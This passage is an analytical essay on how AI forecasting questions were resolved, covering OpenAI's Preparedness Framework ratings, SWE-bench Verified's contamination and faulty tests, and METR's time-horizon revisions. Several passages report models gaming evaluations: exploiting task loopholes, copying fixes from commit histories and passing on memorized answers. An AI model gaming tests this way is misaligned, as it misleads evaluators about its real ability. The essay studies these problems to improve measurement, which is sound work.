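The four risk questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. The original version had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. The questions used "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards.

| Category | Rating in late 2024 | Rating needed for "Yes" | Median probability | Recorded result |
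|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | None |

All four questions asked what OpenAI would report, so forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. Under the original framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, which gave the company a commercial reason to be careful about high ratings. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)*, a post encouraging people to take the survey, suggested that models might master the cybersecurity benchmark before OpenAI's board agreed to raise the cybersecurity rating from low to medium. OpenAI raised it within months, for Deep Research. It also gave o3-mini a medium rating for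 autonomy, and the cybersecurity and autonomy questions both resolved without trouble.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The new framework drops persuasion and the single CBRN category, although its biological and chemical category covers part of CBRN.

In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN and persuasion questions would both resolve as ambiguous. They also reported that o3 and o4-mini had not reached the high threshold in the new biological and chemical category. The final results list no outcome for persuasion, as expected, but they list CBRN as a "Yes".

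The organisers' notes on each resolution are on the survey page. Epoch AI's own explanation uses the old framework's definition of a high CBRN risk, which a model could meet by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat. Many respondents had predicted that models would not do the first, and Epoch AI thought they had not. But it wrote that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" for helping non-experts.

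That is a judgement about what GPT-5.2 could do, whereas the question was whether OpenAI would *report* a high rating. The organisers might reasonably have resolved the question as "Yes" by treating a high rating in the new category as equivalent to a high CBRN rating, but they seemed to reject this approach in May, when they said that the change of categories would prevent a resolution. Someone who read the question literally could also have argued for "No", because OpenAI had stopped issuing CBRN ratings and had never issued a high one.

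Whether CBRN counts as a "Yes" or a "No" has a large effect on how good the forecasts look. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts on cybersecurity and autonomy average 0.14. Including CBRN raises the average to 0.26 if it counts as a "Yes", slightly worse than always answering 50%, and lowers it to 0.12 if it counts as a "No".

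Epoch AI lists as one of the survey's main findings that forecasters underestimated CBRN risk. This finding depends on one disputed resolution, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that they underestimated revenue. The same question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, was still unresolved in July 2026 and showed a probability of 10%.

The organisers could not have known how OpenAI would change its categories, but they could have added a one-sentence fallback, such as "If OpenAI replaces these categories, the closest new category will count, and if there is none, the question will be annulled." Forecasters could then have accounted for a possible new framework.

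### A resolver with forecasts of his own

Lifland took the survey, but he was also in charge of resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. This removed one incentive to resolve questions in his own favor, since he could not gain public credit by doing so. Steinhardt did less to guard against this in 2023, when he resolved the MATH question and then publicly ranked himself near the top.

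Because Lifland forecast anonymously, however, outsiders can't check whether the disputed decisions, such as the "Yes" on CBRN, happened to help his forecasts. If he had published them unscored when the survey closed, anyone could have looked for a pattern, and he would still have been out of the competition. His anonymity also didn't separate him, as resolver, from everyone with an interest in the result. Three colleagues from his organization, the AI Futures Project, appear on the leaderboard under their own names, and two of them finished in the top 16 of 413. There is no sign that he favored them.

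Most other respondents' forecasts were also hard to check, because AI Digest kept individual predictions private by default and listed people under random identifiers unless they chose to show their names. Binksmith and colleagues published the distributions of the group's forecasts on 8 May 2025, well before the deadline, but the cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved by then. For those two questions, outsiders have to trust the organisers' records that the forecasts came first, unless a respondent had published a copy earlier.

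## Several forecasts of one coding test, SWE-bench Verified

Besides AI Digest's respondents, two research groups and a student society published forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for 2025 or the start of 2026. The benchmark tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. Its 500 problems stayed the same throughout, unlike the tasks in OSWorld, so readers can compare the forecasts.

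### What one record contains

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, together with the creators of an older test called SWE-bench. Both tests take "issues" from 12 open-source Python projects. Issues are the bug reports and requests that people post on the code-hosting site GitHub. The projects' maintainers have already resolved every issue used. A model receives an issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

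Many of the original problems were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, about a setting called "copy" that had no effect. To pass, a solution had to show users a warning in the exact words that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems, three to a problem, and dropped any problem in which at least one of the three found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of them, and the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one.

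Binksmith and colleagues list the fields in each record. The table shows those fields filled in for a bug in SymPy, an algebra library. OpenAI gives this bug as an example of a good problem.

| Field | What it holds | In this record |
|---|---|---|
| base_commit | The exact state of the project before the fix | A commit identifier |
| problem_statement | The text the model reads | A function called kernS crashes on the input (2\*x)/(x-1) |
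| FAIL_TO_PASS | Names of tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it | test_kernS, which checks the answer for that input |
| PASS_TO_PASS | Names of tests that already passed and must still pass | SymPy's existing tests of related code |
| environment_setup_commit | Which state of the project to use for installation | A second commit identifier |
| patch | The maintainers' own fix, or "gold patch" | Hidden from the model |

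This dataset is well frozen. The commit identifiers fix the project's code, and the record lists the tests, so no one has to judge whether a solution is good enough. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also built software that runs each problem in its own container, which fixes the software environment.

But evaluators don't always run all 500 problems. OpenAI has used a fixed set of 477 that work on its systems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set of 484. A score of 71% on OpenAI's set could mean a score from 67.7% to 72.3% on the full test, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23 problems.

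### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Published | Target date | Predicted | Best score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Survey closed January 2025 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple agents | February 2025 | January 2026 | 54% | No matching test | Unknown |
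| Harvard student group, median | February 2025 | End of 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% | +13.3 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | +10.5 |

Every forecast of the best score was too high. The student group's figure comes from a 2025 question on Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, which only ten people answered. The forecast in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, covered only a few months but missed by more than the survey's did. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on the test "surprisingly slow". The record rose 2.5 points from a starting point of 72% by mid-2025, while the AI 2027 forecast had implied a rise of 13 points.

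The errors aren't independent, because the forecasters had seen the same recent jump in scores. Some of the survey's respondents told Epoch AI that coding suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others expected companies to train for this test, or pointed out that scores tend to climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the S-curve. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and was puzzled that the record hadn't come closer to 90%.

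As with MATH, the last estimate on Metaculus' public version of the survey question was much closer, at 81.8%, because most of the year's results were out by then.

### From release date to Elo rating to score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a formula instead of a survey to predict the best score at a given date. They needed an input that would be known in advance. Companies no longer publish how much computing power they use to train their leading models, but release dates are always public.

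Their method has two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating on the LM Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. The rating summarises how often users prefer the model's answers to those of other models. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here *x* is the release date, *z* the Elo rating and *y* the score, from 0 to 1. σ is the S-shaped function that Ruan and colleagues used. The researchers fitted the straight line only to "frontier" models, those that no earlier model had beaten, and the S-curve to every model they had scores for.

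Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which is an S-curve in the release date. The researchers also tried fitting such a curve directly. Going through Elo lets them use more data, because data from weaker models also helps to estimate the score that a given rating leads to.

They compared six methods in a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The figures are typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points.

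| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general-ability measure built from other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasting method needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked, so the researchers used the second best, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. The backtest used earlier data to predict later results, but some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecast had to reach almost a year ahead. None of the six benchmarks in the backtest tested agents.

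For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers made two forecasts. The lower one was for "low elicitation", meaning little effort to get the most out of a model. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The higher forecast also drew on the best results from public leaderboards. The scaffold already made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

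The higher forecast of 87% was 6.1 points above the actual record, a smaller error than the backtest suggested. The researchers had warned that they might be underestimating progress, because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, but they overestimated it. Their paper's list of contributions gives slightly different forecasts, 55% and 85%. Using 85% would reduce the error to 4.1 points, so anyone resolving the forecast would have needed to know which figure was official.

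Nobody seems to have published a run of the best models from the end of 2025 in the same simple scaffold, which would settle the 54% forecast. The code is public, so someone could still do this if the models remain available. The forecast was probably too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63 of 95 sampled problems (66%) in Epoch AI's scaffold, though that scaffold may well have been more helpful than the one in the forecast.

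### What "five tries" meant

The records fix the problems and the tests, but not the scaffold, the computing budget or the number of attempts. The number of attempts led to a disagreement about the most influential score of the period, the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues later rejected it as a best-of-five result. Yet Epoch AI's analysis of the same survey lists 71.7% as the starting figure after o3, and the AI Futures Project measured progress from 72%, which is apparently the same score. Lifland co-wrote both the post that rejected the score and AI 2027.

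OpenAI's documents suggest that the rejection was a mistake. The confusion probably came from the company's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which describes models as having "5 tries to generate a candidate patch" and counts a problem as failed if the model fails after five. Taken alone, that description sounds like pass@5. The paper puts o3 22.8 points ahead of o1, whose score OpenAI had given as 48.9%, which implies a score of 71.7% for o3.

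But OpenAI explains the same phrase in the o1 system card, a safety report from December 2024. The model got the extra tries when it produced no patch at all. OpenAI then averaged the success rate over the valid patches and called the result pass@1.

Suppose a model makes five tries at a problem. Three produce nothing, one produces a wrong patch and one a correct patch. The problem then counts as

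- 1 under pass@5, because one try succeeded;
- 1/2 under OpenAI's rule, because one of the two valid patches was correct;
- 1/5 under a strict pass@1 that counts empty answers as failures.

OpenAI's rule is therefore more lenient than a strict pass@1, but it doesn't let a model keep guessing until the hidden tests pass. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a different procedure, which uses another scaffold and averages the results of four tries. By that measure, a version of o3 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored 71%, close to the original 71.7%. A best-of-five score would normally be well above an average, so this is further evidence that the original score was not pass@5. Some doubt remains because OpenAI's documents don't state the metric used for the 71.7% result.

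Both the organisers and OpenAI preferred pass@1 because a software engineer fixing a bug can't consult the hidden tests. The dispute didn't affect the final resolution, since later models scored above 71.7%, but it matters when measuring how fast scores rose in 2025.

Scaffolds have caused larger discrepancies than this. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original test, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron measured 30% for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, against OpenAI's 48.9%. Epoch AI considerably upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so even its own scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

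### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The main argument against freezing a public test is that models may learn the answers. OpenAI warned of this when it released SWE-bench Verified, because the issues and fixes had been on GitHub for years. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty problems.

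To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only the identifier of one problem, Gemini recited much of the problem's text and the exact change that solved it. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases.

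To find faulty problems, OpenAI examined the 138 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault was a test that requires details missing from the issue. In one problem from the code checker Pylint, the tests require a function named get_annotation, so a working solution that uses another name will fail. Other tests check for features beyond those in the issue, as in a SymPy problem that describes one bug but has tests covering three.

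By this count about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If all 82 were impossible, no honest score could exceed

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%,$$

and the record of 80.9% would be almost perfect. The forecasts of 87% and 88% would have been out of reach however good the models became. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100%. With a ceiling of 83.6%, their method could not have overestimated the record by more than 2.7 points.

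Epoch AI is less convinced that faults held scores down. It had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. It also found that 87% of all the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the 82 can't all be impossible. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered nearly impossible.

Contamination may explain how. One of the 31 problems, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Faulty tests lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers, and memorization helps most on those problems. A rise from 75% to 81% could therefore come from better programming, better memory, or both.

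OpenAI does not estimate how many points memorization added. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic's models had held the record for most of the test's history. Still, it published evidence against its own models as well as others. Outsiders can also check the faulty problems, because the dataset is public.

Anyone can still settle the forecasts, because they were about scores, and the score is 80.9% whether or not a model remembered some answers. But the possibility that it did weakens any conclusion about programming ability drawn from the forecasts.

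### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A solution can pass every test and still be unusable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. "PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and "main" is its official version.

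The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to allow for disagreement between reviewers. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

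The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. The models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. Better prompting might also have solved many of the problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

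The acceptance rate also seemed to be rising more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. This would matter a lot to forecasters, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that had held the record, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Forecasting the acceptance rate would be more informative than forecasting the test score, but much harder to check. Reviewers rejected almost a third of the fixes their own projects had once accepted, and METR expects standards to change as AI writes more of the code.

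### Repairing or replacing the test

Correcting SWE-bench Verified could reverse the verdict on old forecasts, as in the CodeFix example. Removing the 82 faulty problems would leave 418. The record of 80.9% corresponds to about 405 solved problems. If none of those solved problems were faulty, the new score would be 97%, and if 31 were, it would be about 89%. The survey's median forecast of 88% was too high on the original test, but on the corrected one it would be either nearly right or too low.

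When a test is corrected, older models also need new scores. In July 2025 OpenAI released a corrected version of SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, and updated all the SWE-Lancer results in its o3 system card. Readers can compare those models with one another on the current page, but they can no longer see the scores that forecasters had at the time.

Another remedy is to replace the problems regularly with ones too recent to be in any model's training data. But each new set will differ in difficulty, and GPT-4o's jump from 16% to 33.2% shows how much the choice of problems can affect a score. A forecaster would have to predict the difficulty of problems that nobody has written yet, or wait for researchers to put the old and new sets on a common scale.

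OpenAI favors private problems and gives GDPval as an example. Professionals write its tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade the results. A private set leaks less easily, so it can stay unchanged for years and keep scores comparable. But outsiders could not have found the faulty Pylint test in a private set.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, 731 of them are public, and OpenAI had found much less contamination in it. An independent auditor soon reported in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

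OpenAI then did its own audit and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are "broken". Models could still score 80.3% because some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

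No single test has taken over the role that SWE-bench Verified had in 2025. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has archived SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks instead of adapting old issues from GitHub.

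## METR's time horizon, a forecast quantity whose task set changes

SWE-bench Verified became much less useful as models approached the highest score they could legitimately reach. METR's "time horizon" has no fixed ceiling, because it expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, and METR can keep adding longer tasks. Many forecasts now use it, including AI 2027. But whenever METR changes the tasks, it rescores models that people have already made forecasts about.

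### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

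According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page with the current results, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times, METR generally uses an expert's estimate. The professionals start with little background on the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project well.

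Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t)\bigr).$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the human time for that task, and σ is the S-shaped function that Ruan and colleagues used. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Every model has its own *h* and β.

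The formula is easier to read as odds of success, which are (*h*/*t*)^β. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours. If β is 1, its odds on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and it has a 33% chance on an eight-hour task. If β is 0.5, those chances are 67% and 41%. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which for this model would be one hour if β is 1 and 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are variants of one another, so each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

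The curve only summarizes results, which can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

On 29 January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. The tasks METR removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

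METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some of the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
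| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This isn't very reassuring, because the old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 21. The new interval is narrower, roughly 3 to 12 hours, mainly because the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

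METR had changed the tasks and the software together, so it also tested the changes separately on three models. The figures are 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3, whose horizon rose with the new tasks under either software. It fits GPT-4o's results less well, because that model's horizon fell to about 6 minutes when either the tasks or the software changed alone. Some of these differences are noise.

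The revision lowered GPT-4's horizons and raised those of newer models, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 is 165.3 days on version 1.0 and 130.8 days on version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster expects the longest time horizon to grow from 5 hours to 40, which is three doublings. On the old trend this takes 3 × 165.3 ≈ 496 days, until 12 May 2027. On the new trend it takes 3 × 130.8 ≈ 392 days, until 28 January 2027. A forecast of 40 hours by the end of March 2027 would therefore look too bold on the old trend and fairly safe on the new one, although no model had improved.

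A forecaster also has to choose where the trend begins, and this choice matters even more. Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. METR gets 196 days when it extends the trend back to 2019 by adding the old estimates for three earlier models. These doubling times correspond to yearly growth of about 17-fold, 7-fold and 3.6-fold. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the update, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

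### A correction that kept the same version number

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The code had included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, where there is little data. A curve that is too flat reaches 50% at a longer task length than it should, so the horizon is overestimated. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR explained later that month, and affected earlier models less.

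The tasks did not change, and METR kept the label "Time Horizon 1.1". A 20% cut turns a horizon of 15 hours into one of 12, so a forecast that some model would pass 14 hours could go from true to false. A forecast therefore needs to specify the version and either the date of the results or the commit of the analysis code. METR's results page lists the correction in a dated log of updates, so an outsider can tell whether a given figure came before or after it.

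METR's post also shows how sensitive the longest horizons had become to a few task results. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

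METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. The one that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting used the same β for every model and would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Even so, METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that it is hard to tell models apart in this range.

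### What outsiders can recompute

METR has published its analysis code and its data for both versions. Outsiders can refit the curves, check the doubling times and try other assumptions without running any models. They can also use the results for the same models on both versions to study how to convert horizons from one version to the other, as Costa did.

METR's time horizon estimates from versions 1.0 and 1.1 are not interchangeable. Someone who took GPT-5's horizon from version 1.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's from version 1.1 would conclude that Claude Opus 4.5's was 132% longer. When both are measured on version 1.1, it is 50% longer.

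Outsiders can rerun at most 34 of the 228 tasks, because METR keeps the rest private to limit contamination. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks, since Opus 4.6 did particularly well on the five from RE-Bench, all of which are public.

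Outside researchers have found problems that can be identified without access to the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the curve fitted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. The post objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

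Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models to test the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty mostly follows this pattern, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon on version 1.1 was about 3.5 minutes, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may have come from crossing this range.

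A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), focused on errors in the human times. It found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

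If an error multiplies every horizon by the same number *c*, then log(*ch*) = log *c* + log *h*, so the whole trend line moves up or down and its slope stays the same. Only errors that affect some models more than others can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR introduced one such error by giving the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but couldn't test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

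A forecast of the doubling time is therefore safer from revisions than a forecast that some model will reach a 24-hour horizon. Revisions can still change the doubling time, as version 1.1 did by lowering GPT-4's horizons and raising GPT-5's.

### The doubling-time question for 2026

AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026 asked about the doubling time. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is the matching market, and a comment there gives the calculation:

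1. Find the models that set a new record for time horizon when they were released.
2. Take the latest one and all the others from the 12 months before its release.
3. Plot the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Divide the natural logarithm of 2 by the slope, and convert the result to months.

Traders often estimated the doubling time from two records a year apart. On version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the record reached 24 hours a year later, it would have grown by a factor of 4.98, which is log₂ 4.98 ≈ 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On version 1.1, the model's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, so the same 24-hour record gives a doubling time of just over 5.5 months. The market groups outcomes into half-month ranges, so the revision alone moves this forecast from the 5–5.5 range to the next one.

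AI Digest's respondents couldn't have allowed for this. According to a comment on the market, the survey closed on 25 January 2026, four days before METR released version 1.1. Traders on Manifold could still adjust, and one pointed out that higher figures for late 2025 would make growth in 2026 look slower.

The shortcut leaves out the models between the first and last. If four record-setters released at four-month intervals have horizons of 5, 8, 12.5 and 20 hours, the fitted doubling time is 6.0 months. If their horizons are 5, 5.5, 18 and 20 hours, it is 5.2 months, even though the first and last horizons are the same. An advantage of the fitted line is that one unusually high or low measurement affects it less than it would affect an estimate based on only two models.

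Anyone with METR's data can do this calculation. One trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the seven record-setting models in the year up to the release of Opus 4.6.

In March 2026 the market gave a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under 4.5 months, including an 18% chance that it would be under three months. Doubling every three months would raise the record 16-fold in a year, from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 85 hours, but no task in version 1.1 takes more than 30 hours.

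The suite's limits were already a problem by then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite, released only weeks earlier, as "nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even a doubling time of seven months would have taken the record to about 17.5 hours within a year. By this rough calculation, traders had put more than 90% of their probability on outcomes that version 1.1 couldn't measure reliably.

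### Successors, adjustments and ambiguous questions

The organisers had expected METR to change its tasks. Under the rules on Manifold, the question resolves using a new task suite if the suite is a "clear successor" and its tasks are of "comparable difficulty" to old tasks of the same length. Lifland makes the final decision, as in the 2025 survey.

They chose a different rule for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from results on 37 benchmarks. The survey asked for the highest score in 2026. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought 170–175 the most likely range, at 29%. If Epoch AI changes its method, scale or set of benchmarks, the question resolves on the latest official scores. But if the scores no longer mean the same thing, Lifland may convert them to the old scale or declare the question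 ambiguous.

| Clause | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a clear successor | METR doubling time | Someone has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable |
| Use the latest official scores | Epoch Capabilities Index | A change of scale can decide the outcome |
| Convert the scores to the old scale | Epoch Capabilities Index | The resolver chooses the conversion after seeing the scores |
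| Declare the question ambiguous | Epoch Capabilities Index | Forecasters get no verdict |

Suppose the best model scores 172, and Epoch AI then adds several harder benchmarks and recalculates its score as 168. The answer is 165–170 under the latest official scores, but 170–175 if Lifland decides that the meaning of the scores has changed and converts them back to the old scale. The rules don't specify how large a change has to be before he can do this, so a forecaster who understood the models perfectly could still choose the wrong range.

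"Comparable difficulty" in the METR clause is also unclear. Two tasks that each take people four hours are equally hard by METR's measure, but one may be much easier for a model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between versions 1.0 and 1.1, partly because it did better on the new mix of tasks. If the clause refers to difficulty for models, even version 1.1 may not qualify.

A strict freeze would avoid these arguments. The question would name version 1.1 and a commit of the analysis code, and later revisions wouldn't count. This works well while the best models are far from the suite's limit and METR keeps testing new models on it. It would have been a poor choice for a year-long question in 2026, because the record was likely to pass 16 hours under almost any forecast. METR would also have had to spend time running an outdated suite to settle other people's forecasts.

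The successor clause keeps the question meaningful, but it requires forecasters to predict METR's choices as well as AI progress. Those choices depend partly on money and time. A reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* estimates that collecting even an incomplete set of human times for the existing tasks took several researcher-years. It also warns that longer tasks will be much harder to build and less realistic, since most real work lasting more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

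For a quantity that outgrows its tests this quickly, a successor clause is better than a strict freeze, provided that it leaves less to the resolver. A future question could use this rule:

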